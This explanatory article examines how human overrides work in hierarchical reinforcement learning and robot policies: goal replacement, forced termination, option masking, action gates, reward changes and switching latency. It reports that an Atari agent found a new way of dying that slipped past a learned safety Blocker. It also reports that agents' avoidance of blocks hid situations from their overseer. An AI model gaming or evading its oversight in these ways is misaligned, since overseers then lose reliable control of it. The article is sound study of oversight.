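# Human override in hierarchical reinforcement learning: do changed goals and pauses work when sub-policies are learned?

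## How does hierarchical reinforcement learning divide a decision?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent's decisions between levels. A high-level policy chooses what to do for the next stretch of time, and one or more learned sub-policies turn that choice into individual actions.

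*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes what designers hope to gain from this. An agent that commits to a purposeful sequence of actions explores more usefully than one that tries single actions. It can trace a late success back to a handful of large decisions instead of thousands of small ones, and it can reuse a skill in a new task. People overseeing the agent also benefit, because a sequence like "reach the stairs", "descend to the first floor" is far easier to follow and correct than the forces at a robot's joints. But a fixed set of skills can rule out the best behaviour, as when a robot with a standard way of opening doors meets a stuck one that needs a push and a jiggle.

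### States, rewards and values

A warehouse robot might have a high-level policy with three choices: "fetch a box from the yard", "sort boxes" and "return to the dock". At each time step, the robot is in a state that includes everything affecting what happens next, such as its position, the angle of its arm, the locations of the boxes and its remaining charge. It takes an action, which here is one set of commands to the wheel and arm motors. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The reward might be 1 for each box that reaches the sorting bay and 0 otherwise. If the probabilities of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, this is a Markov decision process (MDP).

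A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. How much less depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is

rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

so that with γ = 0.99 a delivery a hundred steps later than another is worth about 0.37 as much. The value of a state under a policy is the total the agent can expect from that state on if it keeps to the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a in state s.

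Q-learning, which Klissarov and colleagues think is probably the most used way of estimating the best policy, keeps a running guess at every Q(s, a) and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the step size α sets how far one experience moves the guess. On-policy methods learn the value of the policy that is choosing the actions. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, learn the value of one policy from data that another policy produced.

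### Choosing among sub-policies

Nothing so far lasts longer than one time step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added duration with the option, which remains the standard formal unit of the field. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π, the sub-policy, gives the probability of each action while the option runs.
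- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

For "fetch a box from the yard", the initiation set I might contain the states in which the gripper is empty and the battery has enough charge for the trip. The termination condition β would be 0 along the way and 1 once the box is in the bay. It should also be 1 wherever the sub-policy cannot work. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a docking routine that works only while the charger is in sight and ends when the robot loses sight of it. A designer may also want a time limit, which requires a slightly wider definition because termination must then depend on how long the option has been running as well as on the current state.

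In the basic scheme, which researchers know as call-and-return, the high-level policy picks an option from those that may start in the current state. The sub-policy acts, and after each step the option ends with probability β or continues. When it ends, the high-level policy picks again. Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP together with any fixed set of options, each of which runs to its end, forms a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP). This is a decision process whose actions take varying amounts of time. The theorem is useful because learning methods for SMDPs already existed, and the high-level policy can use them unchanged. The SMDP form of Q-learning makes one correction each time an option ends:

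Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The symbols now refer to whole options. Q(s, o) is the estimated value of starting option o in state s, and s′ is the state in which o ended, k time steps later. The reward r is the sum of the rewards the agent collected during those steps, discounted back to the start: rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₖ. The maximum runs over the options o′ that may start in s′, and γᵏ discounts their value over the k steps. α is still the step size.

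Suppose the robot leaves the dock on a fetch that lasts 100 steps and earns its only reward, 1, on the last step. With γ = 0.99, r is 0.99⁹⁹, about 0.370, and γᵏ is about 0.366. If the best option at the bay has an estimated value of 0.5 and the old estimate for fetching was 0.4, the bracket equals 0.370 + 0.366 × 0.5 − 0.4, or about 0.153. With α = 0.1, the estimate for fetching rises to about 0.415.

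The robot's actions during those 100 steps affect the calculation only through r, k and s′. A fetch that took a sensible route and one that scraped along a wall are therefore identical at the upper level if they earned the same reward in the same time and ended in the same state. Sutton and colleagues consider it needlessly limiting to treat options as indivisible units. In the second half of their paper, they work with the internal structure of options, for example by letting an agent drop an option before it finishes.

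Their demonstration uses a small grid of four rooms, in which each move goes in the wrong direction a third of the time. The agent has eight ready-made options for walking to a doorway. From the first episode, it reached its goal much faster with these options than with single moves. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent restricted to the doorway options did worse in the long run than agents that could also take single steps, because no option led to the goal. A person choosing on the agent's behalf is likewise limited to what the available options can do.

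### Setting a goal for one sub-policy

The other main design is older. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) describes a chain of managers and sub-managers, in which a manager can control its sub-managers by choosing among them or by setting them tasks. Dayan and Hinton studied only task-setting, with one sub-manager available at any moment.

The test maze was divided into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on down to single squares. A manager at one level issues a command such as "go south", which becomes part of the state of the sub-manager below. The sub-manager therefore keeps separate action values for the same place under different commands. It is rewarded for carrying out the command, even if the command was a poor one. On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the system started out slower than ordinary Q-learning and then learned much faster, and the same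 happened after the experimenters moved the goal. The system had also learned how to get around the maze in general, including moves that the current goal did not require.

At the start of training, a command is just an extra number in the sub-manager's input and has no meaning to the sub-manager. Dayan and Hinton say that any meaning it later has lies in how it influences the sub-manager's choices. An English label makes this easy to forget. "Return to the dock" is the designer's name for an input, and only training connects that input with docking.

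*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) carried the design over to deep neural networks. The upper module, the Manager, outputs a goal vector, which is a direction in which the agent's internal summary of the game should move over the next 10 steps. The lower module, the Worker, picks an action at every step. The system adds up the Manager's recent goals, and a linear map turns the sum into a short vector w. The Worker produces a matrix U with one row for each action, and the action probabilities come from the product Uw. Because the linear map has no constant term, w cannot stay fixed at a non-zero value regardless of the Manager's goals, and the paper concludes that the goal always influences the final policy. This guarantees some influence, but what that influence is depends on U and the linear map, which are both learned.

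The Worker trains on a weighted sum of two rewards, one for moving in the direction of the goal and one from the game itself. Dayan and Hinton had given the lower levels none of the outside reward. The goals are also much harder to read than a command like "go south". To find out what the goals meant in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Vezhnevets and colleagues had to search for the later moments of play that best matched each direction. The most frequent matches were useful waypoints.

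### How far apart are the two designs?

Options and goal-conditioned policies differ little in their formal descriptions. An option needs a label, and Klissarov and colleagues allow the label to be an index, a goal, a vector or a sentence. A single policy that takes a goal as input then amounts to a family of options, one for each goal. Researchers now often write both designs in the same form. In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, a high-level policy outputs an option, and a low-level policy receives that option along with the current state.

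*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) distinguishes goal-driven workers from options by their rewards. A goal-driven worker has its own pseudo-reward, a training signal for progress towards the current subgoal, while the options framework has only the task reward. This distinction holds for the textbook versions, but in practice many option methods give each option its own reward too, so it does not separate real systems very cleanly.

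For a person who wants to intervene, the more important difference is probably whether the sub-policies are separate networks or share one. If the warehouse robot has three separately trained sub-policies, switching from "fetch" to "return to the dock" gives control of the motors to a different network, which has only learned to dock. If the robot has one network with a goal input, the same network keeps controlling the motors while one of its inputs changes. A shared network can apply what it learned about steering for one goal to the next, and it may cope with goals that never came up in training. But it also stores the fetching and docking behaviours in the same weights, and only its response to the goal input keeps them separate.

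Both designs have to maintain a choice over time. Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, combines them by treating the goal as a variable inside the agent. At each step the sub-policy outputs an action and a yes-or-no signal, "done". The agent keeps its current goal until the signal is yes, and then the high-level policy selects a new one. A penalty in training discourages the sub-policy from signaling "done" before the goal is reached.

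### One fetch, from choice to motor commands

The warehouse robot stands at the dock with an empty gripper. Its high-level policy receives the state, compares the estimated values of the three choices and selects "fetch a box from the yard". If the robot has separate sub-policies, the fetching sub-policy takes control. If it has one shared sub-policy, the agent writes "fetch" into that sub-policy's goal input.

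The high-level policy now does nothing until the option ends. Many times a second, the sub-policy receives the camera images, the joint angles and the goal, and outputs wheel speeds and arm movements. The agent contains no written instructions such as "drive through the gate" or "close the gripper"; these steps exist only as regularities in what the sub-policy does. After every time step, the termination condition gives a probability of ending the option, which stays near zero for most of the trip. The robot reaches the yard, grips a box, drives back and sets it down in the bay. The termination probability then jumps to near one and the option ends. Control returns to the high-level policy, which makes the single correction from the worked case above if it is still learning, then chooses again, perhaps "sort boxes".

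One decision at the top level covers a hundred or more at the bottom, and the top level passes down only the word "fetch".

### Where the design is in use

The most visible examples in 2025 and 2026 are robots that run on two large models. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, looks at the scene and writes a short instruction. A vision-language-action model, trained further on robot data, turns the instruction into movement. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes such systems in the language of options, with the first model selecting the option, the second as the policy inside it, and a timer or success detector as the termination condition. The study counts Gemini Robotics 1.5, Hi Robot, π0.5 and Helix among these systems, and reports that results depend heavily on how well the action model follows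 instructions.

Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, used this arrangement to clean rooms, prepare meals and make tea, in runs of up to 12 minutes. Their high-level policy re-evaluates the subtask at every round of inference, so there is no separate termination condition. The robot continues with a subtask until the policy selects a different one. They point out that better motor control cannot in general fix a bad high-level choice, since the robot "may execute the wrong subtask perfectly".

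The older design of choosing from a set of skills is still used. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model tidies a kitchen by calling a humanoid robot's ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, with no action model in between.

Not every capable robot has a hierarchy. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, separates true hierarchies from single networks and from paired networks that exchange only internal features. It classes π0.5 as a single network because the same network produces the subtask and then the actions, although Hu and colleagues list it as hierarchical. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) places the upper level inside the activations of a pretrained model. Warehouses already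 use action models, which can be single networks. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that its model halved the human interventions that its robots caused. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra can steer a robot arm with no robotics model below it, though it pauses for seconds at a time between movements.

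These action models are also trained differently, learning largely by imitating recorded demonstrations, with reinforcement learning added later, if at all. Because they share the structure of a hierarchical reinforcement learner, findings about how a goal passes from one level to the next may well apply to them. It is less clear whether findings about how a pseudo-reward affects a sub-policy also apply.

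Kadam and Parsa write the hierarchical type as a product of two policies:

π(A | o) = π_low(A | I, q, z) × π_high(z | I, ℓ)

The user's instruction is ℓ, the camera images are I, the robot's joint readings are q, and o stands for all these inputs together. A is the next short sequence of actions. The upper level sends the lower level a command z, which may be a phrase, a path drawn on the image or a picture of the desired result. The instruction ℓ appears only in the upper factor, so it can affect the motors only through z.

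That makes z the natural place for a person to intervene. In the warehouse robot, z is a readable phrase, and replacing "fetch a box from the yard" with "return to the dock" is easy in software. But how the motors respond to the new phrase depends on what the sub-policy has learned. The question is how far a person can rely on a changed goal or a pause when its effect depends on a learned component.

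## Where can a person step in, and what does each intervention rely on?

Suppose the warehouse robot is halfway to the yard to fetch a box when its supervisor notices people walking there. She can intervene at five control points, the places in the system where a person's input can change what the robot does. She can replace the goal at the next decision, force the running option to end, remove "fetch a box from the yard" from the available options, block or replace single actions, or change a reward and retrain the robot.

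| Intervention | What the person must observe | Signal | Learned parts that must respond correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the goal at the next decision | The current goal, and which other goal suits the scene | The new goal, in place of the high-level policy's choice | The termination condition, so that a decision comes up; the sub-policy under the new goal |
| Force the running option to end | That the current option is going wrong | A termination probability of 1 for one time step | The high-level policy, which chooses again; the sub-policy that it starts |
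| Remove an option from the menu | That one option is unsuitable for the time being | A mark of "unavailable" against that option | The high-level policy, choosing from what is left; every other sub-policy, which must not produce the same behaviour |
| Block or replace single actions | The state and the proposed action, at every time step | A veto or a substitute action | None for the block itself; the sub-policy for whatever comes next |
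| Change a reward and retrain | Behaviour over many runs, and the fault in the reward | A new reward function | Every policy that trains on that reward |

### Steering through the options

Goal override replaces the high-level policy's choice with the supervisor's goal, such as "return to the dock", regardless of which option had the highest estimated value. But the new goal takes effect only after the current fetch ends, and in many systems the termination condition is itself a trained function. The sub-policy must then respond to "return to the dock" by docking.

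In *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018) worked out how much time a person needs to supervise each level. Their expert reviews a run afterwards and can name the right subgoal at each high-level decision, name the right action at each time step, or only check whether the sub-policy reached its subgoal. They assume that labelling time is proportional to the number of decisions, while checking means looking at the final state and takes the same time however long the run was. A 100-step fetch therefore needs one subgoal label or 100 action labels. The expert labels individual actions only where the subgoal was right and the sub-policy failed to reach it.

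The warehouse supervisor must make the same diagnosis while the robot is moving. If the robot drives into the yard because its goal is "fetch", the remedy is a new goal. If it drives there under "return to the dock", the fault is in the sub-policy, and changing the label may not help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about robots that pass phrases between levels. People can read and correct these phrases, but the phrases must be reliably linked to objects and movements, and the system needs feedback from execution to reveal mismatches. The automated supervisor in *Body and Soul* (2026) tracks the current stage of a task against the full instruction, so it can detect when the robot grasps the wrong object, even if the grasp itself is precise. It revises the instruction first and takes over the movement only if needed, for a limited time.

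To force the fetch to end, the software treats the termination condition's output as 1 for one time step. The high-level policy then chooses again, but the robot's state has barely changed, so the policy may well choose "fetch" again.

Agents can also interrupt their own options. Klissarov and colleagues describe a scheme in which the agent checks every k steps whether to replace the running option, so with k = 1 it chooses again at every time step. Sutton and colleagues proved that, when the options are fixed, an agent never does worse by switching whenever continuing is worth less than choosing again. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the result to agents that maximise reward per time step.

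*When Do Options Help?* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes correct values. In the paper's counterexample, an alternative is worth 3/4 but its estimate starts at 0, so the agent continues its current option and never collects the experience that would correct the estimate. A person who knows better could force the option to end, but the agent would then choose its next option using the same wrong estimate. Forcing an option to end is probably much more useful when the person also sets a new goal.

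Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, use an option menu on a real robot arm. Their high-level policy chooses among three options: the task policy that the arm is still learning, a controller that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and a program of ready-made movements called CodePolicy. An availability mask m gives each option a 1 or a 0, and the high-level policy picks

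ω = argmax Q(x, ω), over the options with m(ω) = 1

where x is its input and Q(x, ω) the estimated value of option ω. The zeros come from automatic feasibility checks, but a supervisor's zero would work in the same way.

The mask reliably removes an option from the available choices, but another option may produce the same behaviour. *When Do Options Help?* notes that where rewards and next states depend only on the action, two options that output the same action are duplicates. If "sort boxes" has learned to drive to the yard whenever the bay is empty, the robot can still drive among the people there when "fetch" is masked. A mask that applies only when the robot chooses its next option also does not stop a fetch already under way.

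Removal can also do more harm than intended. When Lin and colleagues left CodePolicy out throughout training, final success fell from 88% to zero in a ring-transfer task and from 85% to zero in towel folding, because the task policy had hardly any successful examples to learn from.

A changed reward affects the robot's behaviour only through training. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* gives each option its own reward and the high-level policy a separate one, so the supervisor could penalise driving near people during "fetch" or penalise choosing "fetch" when people are around. The second penalty may make the robot fetch less often without changing how it drives when it does, because the high-level policy's update does not include the route.

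### Effects by construction and effects through learning

Write the sub-policy as π(a | s, z), the probability of action a in state s under goal z. A goal override replaces z with z′. If training has left the network with nearly the same action probabilities under both goals in that state, then

π(a | s, z′) ≈ π(a | s, z)

and the robot carries on as before, although its software now lists the new goal. An action gate, a component between the learned policies and the motors, works on the output instead:

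executed action = a if the gate allows a in state s, and a* otherwise

where a* is a substitute action. A blocked action never reaches the motors, whatever the weights of the network are. For this to hold, the hardware and software must work and every command must pass through the gate. Nothing has to be true of how the policies trained. An action gate takes effect by construction, then, and a goal override takes effect only if the sub-policy responds to the new goal.

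Forcing an option to end and removing it from the available options are both guaranteed by design to stop it from running, but what the agent does afterwards depends on learned behaviour.

In Lin and colleagues' system, software periodically overrides the high-level policy and selects the task policy for a while. It then measures whether the arm covers enough of the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The override always succeeds in selecting the task policy, but what the arm then does depends on how far training has progressed. In the ring task, the task policy's success rate, which the researchers measured separately, rose from 0 to 88% over the run. That increase is evidence of competence at one task, but it doesn't show whether a policy responds to a change of goal.

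A veto at the gate blocks an action but doesn't give the robot a new plan. If the gate holds the robot at the entrance to the yard, the goal is still "fetch", and the sub-policy may propose the same forward movement at every time step. Substituting zero speed may be sensible on a flat floor but not when the robot has a box half lifted, which is a problem for physical stopping and safety layers. The gate also relies on someone recognising the bad action. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) say that having a person replace actions guarantees zero violations only if that person can always supply the right action. They add that the human labour required makes the method hard to scale to complex environments.

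### Blocking actions in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of action blocking. In its scheme, called human-intervention reinforcement learning, a person sees the state and the agent's proposed action at each time step. If the person judges the action catastrophic, meaning unacceptable under any circumstances, the game receives a safe action instead and the agent receives a penalty.

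Nobody can watch an agent for millions of frames, so a person oversaw it for only 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. A neural network called the Blocker was then trained to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers set its threshold so that it was more likely to block a harmless action than to miss a catastrophic one.

The longer version of the paper, from 2017, covers three games. Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe as the paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, the agent shooting its own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and the agent dying on the first level in *Road Runner*. They chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. To replace a blocked action, the gate sent "up" in *Pong* and the agent's own action without the shot in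 *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, the agent had to choose again until the Blocker allowed an action.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all of them in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and the agents still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, it cut deaths 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not eliminate them. The *Pong* Blocker also worked when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

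Each of these agents had a single policy without a hierarchy. A gate below a hierarchy would also receive a state and an action, so there is little reason to expect enforcement to work differently.

Saunders and colleagues also tested changing the reward alone. They gave comparison agents the penalty without the block, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, the researchers traced this to forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone gets no new examples of the penalty, and further training gradually erases what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and three in ten. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always take its most probable action.

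The scheme failed in *Road Runner*. An agent can earn more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, its pursuer. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

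The Blocker probably did not classify the new way of dying as catastrophic, so the gate was not triggered. An action gate with a learned trigger does not depend on how the policy was trained, but it does depend on how the trigger was trained. The policy can find the trigger's mistakes just by exploring for reward.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human time that the scheme needs:

C = t × ρ × N

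Here t is the time a person takes per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For *Pong*, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 gives about 4.4 hours. But ρ was low only because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. For an agent that already avoids them, ρ is around 100,000, so a person would have to watch for about 110 days to collect enough examples.

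Blocking an agent's actions can also keep the overseer from seeing some situations. In *Space Invaders*, the agent responded to blocks at the left barrier by staying to the left of it, so the overseer rarely saw it near the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling would otherwise have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

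### Takeover on real robots

In robot learning, people now routinely take control during training, mostly to speed it up. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an operator with a 3D mouse can take over at any time step, and the robot then executes the operator's action instead of the policy's. Training took one to two and a half hours on most tasks, which included inserting computer parts and assembling a shelf, and the resulting policies succeeded in every evaluation trial. Policies trained only to imitate people, with the same amount of human data, succeeded about 50% of the time on average. Luo and colleagues advise short, specific corrections because persistent long takeovers that end in success make the value estimates too high and can destabilise training.

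The operator also has to judge when to return control to the robot. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), a person watches the robot, pauses it with a button, steers it back to an acceptable state, and then stops moving the mouse to return control.

People are not especially good at supplying a better action when they step in. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised simulated robots in three tasks for about 200,000 time steps and took control for about 40,000 of them. Scored with a value function from a separately trained reference policy, the human corrections were worse than both that policy's actions and human demonstrations. The robots' final policies also preferred different actions from the human corrections in the same states. Part of this gap may be a difference of method, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right, because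 people and the final policies both succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time.

The timing of the interventions matters more for a gate. The robot's proposed action scored about the same at the moments when people stepped in as at other moments. What set those moments apart was a lack of progress over the preceding steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model an intervention as likely when

V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

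where V is the reference value of a state, k the number of steps looked back, and δ a threshold. A supervisor who reacts to stalls could easily miss one fast, harmful movement. These participants were helping a robot learn, however, and people with instructions to prevent harm might watch differently.

Some interfaces give the person only part of the control. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) has a full-takeover mode and a shared mode, in which the policy stays in control and the operator's input adds small local corrections to its commands. Blending may avoid the abrupt jumps in robot hands that *ROVE* (2026) reports from earlier work, which were caused by a mismatch at the moment of takeover. But in the shared mode the executed command still includes the policy's output, so the design does not guarantee that the person's correction will prevail.

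Much of the 2026 work is meant to reduce reliance on people. *UniIntervene* (2026) detects unproductive exploration and runs a learned recovery policy, and it needed 57% fewer human interventions than earlier methods. *AutoIntervene* (2026) keeps the human operator but uses calibrated scores to determine when control passes to the operator and back. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a network to predict takeovers and uses the prediction as a warning signal for the policy.

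In Lin and colleagues' five real-world tasks, a person controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% under Luo and colleagues' method. Average success was 90%, compared with 84%. Total intervention hardly changed, since people and automatic controllers together still controlled 56% of the steps, but a learned high-level policy made most of the decisions about when to intervene. Lin and colleagues kept human takeover separate from the options this policy chooses from, so takeover ends whatever option is running and doesn't depend on the policy selecting it.

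Unnecessary interventions can disrupt attempts that would otherwise succeed. *Body and Soul* cites evidence of this from a comparison of alternative continuations from the same point in a run.

All of these methods need a task slow enough for someone to step in. Saunders and colleagues rule out tasks that are fast by nature. Luo and colleagues considered live correction impractical for a task in which a robot whips a single block out of a Jenga tower, and gave the robot 30 recorded demonstrations instead.

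## How long does a new goal or a stop take to reach the actions?

Whether a task is slow enough for someone to step in depends partly on the robot's software, because a new goal may not affect the motors immediately. Under call-and-return execution, the new goal waits until the running option ends on its own. With polling, the high-level policy reconsiders its choice at every time step, so a new goal waits one step at most. The household robot of Cai and colleagues comes close to polling. Many other systems choose a new goal at fixed intervals.

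### How far the robot travels in the meantime

Suppose the warehouse robot sends 50 commands a second to its motors, chooses a goal every 2 seconds and drives at 1.5 metres per second. The supervisor sees people in the yard and enters "return to the dock". Her input may arrive at any point in the 2-second interval, so the robot follows the old goal for another 1 second on average, covering 1.5 metres, and 2 seconds at worst, covering 3 metres. An action gate checks every command, so it acts within 0.02 seconds, in which the robot moves at most 3 centimetres.

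Braking adds to these distances. A robot that decelerates at 2 m/s² needs v²/2a, or about 0.56 metres, to stop from this speed. The gate therefore stops it within about 0.6 metres, while the new goal takes 2.1 to 3.6 metres, even if the sub-policy brakes as soon as the goal changes.

If options end themselves at irregular times, the wait has no fixed limit. Suppose the termination probability is 0.01 at every step. An option still lasts 2 seconds on average, but one that has already run for a second is no closer to its end than one that has just started. The average wait is therefore 2 seconds instead of 1, and about 13% of waits are longer than 4 seconds. For options of varying duration T, the average wait is

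E[T²] / (2 E[T])

where E means the average. A few very long options can dominate this figure, partly because a person is more likely to step in during a long option than during a short one.

Polling removes most of the wait, but the high-level policy may switch back to "fetch" 0.02 seconds after the supervisor's goal takes effect, as it may after a forced ending. The software therefore has to keep her goal in place for as long as she wants it, whatever the high-level policy outputs.

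### When an agent gains by switching early

Sutton and colleagues call their result on switching early the interruption theorem, and it rests on a comparison of two values. Let μ be the high-level policy and Q(s, o) the value of continuing option o from state s until it ends and then following μ. The value of choosing again now is

V(s) = Σ μ(s, q) Q(s, q), summed over the available options q

If each option also ends in states where Q(s, o) < V(s), and the sub-policies and μ stay the same, the agent does strictly better than with the original options from any state where it has some chance of ending an option early this way. It does no worse from any other state.

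The proof begins by changing only the option that is running now, with the old behaviour resuming afterwards. Runs that never meet an early ending are the same as before. If a run does meet one, in state s′, the changed agent can expect V(s′) from there on. The unchanged agent would have ended the option there with probability β(s′) and otherwise continued, so it can expect

β(s′) V(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o)

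The unchanged agent's expected value is never more than V(s′), because Q(s′, o) is smaller than V(s′) wherever the agent interrupts. If choosing again is worth 0.7, continuing is worth 0.6 and β(s′) is 0.1, the expected value is 0.61 for the unchanged agent and 0.7 for the changed one. Interrupting one option therefore does not lower the expected value. The same argument applies to each later option, so the new behaviour can replace the old entirely without lowering it.

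In one of their demonstrations, a point has to cross a plane to a goal in as few steps as possible. Each of its seven options heads straight for one landmark and works only within a certain distance of it. An agent that completes every option goes from landmark to landmark and takes 600 steps. With interruption, it cuts the corners and takes 474, while the best path made of single moves takes 425. The improvement requires little extra computation because the agent has already computed the option values. In another task, a mass has to move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2, with one option that stops it at 1 and another that stops it at 2. Interruption cuts the time from over 200 steps to 121 because the mass no longer slows almost to a standstill halfway.

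None of this carries over to human override. The proof requires that, at every interruption, continuing is worth less than choosing again by the agent's own values. A supervisor often steps in where those values favour continuing. If the robot's reward counts only delivered boxes, it might value the current fetch at 0.9 and a return to the dock at 0.3. Sending it to the dock then lowers the value by 0.6, which reverses the inequality in the proof. The supervisor may still be right, because the reward leaves out the people in the yard, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the result. The version in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* has the same condition.

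### Which part of the agent decides to switch?

An agent can also learn when to end an option. In *Learning to Interrupt*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2018) kept hand-designed sub-policies and trained only the high-level policy and the termination conditions. Their update raises the probability of ending an option in states where the next step turned out worse than expected. In a grid of four rooms, they blocked one of three hallways at random for up to 20 steps. After about 200 episodes, the agent with learned termination reached the goal sooner than an agent that always finished its options, because it abandoned an option whose hallway was blocked.

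This agent had learned to respond to events that lowered its reward in training. The warehouse robot would not end its fetch because people were in the yard unless similar scenes had lowered its reward. Training termination conditions on reward can also cause option collapse, in which options end at every step or one option runs for the whole task.

Later designs differ in which part of the agent controls the timing. Zhou and Yu (2020), in *Temporal-adaptive Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, gave that control to the sub-policy. In their method, TEMPLE, the high-level policy proposes a command ĥ at every step, and the sub-policy outputs a number c between 0 and 1 along with its action. The command that the sub-policy receives at the next step is a blend:

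hₜ = cₜ₋₁ ĥₜ + (1 − cₜ₋₁) hₜ₋₁

The closer c is to 1, the more of the old command the new one replaces at each step. If a supervisor replaces ĥ with her own command and c stays constant, her command makes up 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ of the blend after n steps. At 50 steps a second, her share after one second is 92% if c = 0.05 and about 5% if c = 0.001.

Zhou and Yu tested TEMPLE in a grid of rooms where the agent had to collect keys in order. TEMPLE learned well with up to four keys, while the same network without the temporal switch failed with three or four. The value of c rose when the command changed, at irregular intervals. So the sub-policy had learned to accept new commands at the turning points of its task, but a supervisor's command can come at any time. To ensure that it arrives, the software would have to write it directly into h, bypassing the blend.

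*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) introduces HiTS, a method in which the high-level policy outputs a subgoal together with a number of steps. The sub-policy counts down the steps and earns its reward only if it is at the subgoal when the count reaches zero. The high-level policy doesn't choose again until the count ends. The timing is fixed because a sub-policy that gets faster during training reaches the same subgoals earlier, which disrupts any plan that has to meet a moving object. In a game where the agent must set a platform moving at the right moment, HiTS succeeded about 86% of the time, compared with about 40% for a method with untimed subgoals.

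HiTS makes the wait predictable, since the countdown shows exactly when the next decision will come. But the wait may be long, because the high-level policy receives a small penalty for every subgoal it issues, which favours long intervals. Nothing can cut an interval short. Gürtler and colleagues also tried attaching a clock time to each subgoal in the older method. Agents that missed the time kept pursuing the subgoal until they ran out of allotted actions. An agent could likewise keep pursuing a supervisor's goal past its deadline if the goal arrived late.

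Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, added a check at every step to HiTS. The high-level policy keeps proposing a subgoal for the present state, and the agent compares the proposal with the subgoal it is pursuing. Each proposal reuses the random draw behind the current subgoal, so exploration noise alone doesn't cause a switch. One version of the method, EAT(Q), switches when

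Q(s, proposed) − Q(s, current) > α δ

where δ is a running estimate of how much these values normally vary and α is 0.5. The other version, EAT(geom), ignores values. It works out the average velocity that each subgoal requires, and switches when the two velocities differ by more than their average length.

The researchers compared both versions with HiTS on seven benchmarks, two of which included random events. They plotted the success rates as curves and described the differences in words.

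| Benchmark | Random events | Success compared with HiTS |
|---|---|---|
| Drawbridge | None | Higher, nearly perfect |
| Ant4Rooms | None | Higher |
| UR5Reacher | None | Equal |
| Pendulum | None | No gain reported |
| Platforms | None | No gain reported |
| NoisyDrawbridge | The bridge opens at step 400, 500 or 600 | Higher |
| NoisyPlatforms | The active platform freezes with probability 0.005 per step, at most twice | Higher |

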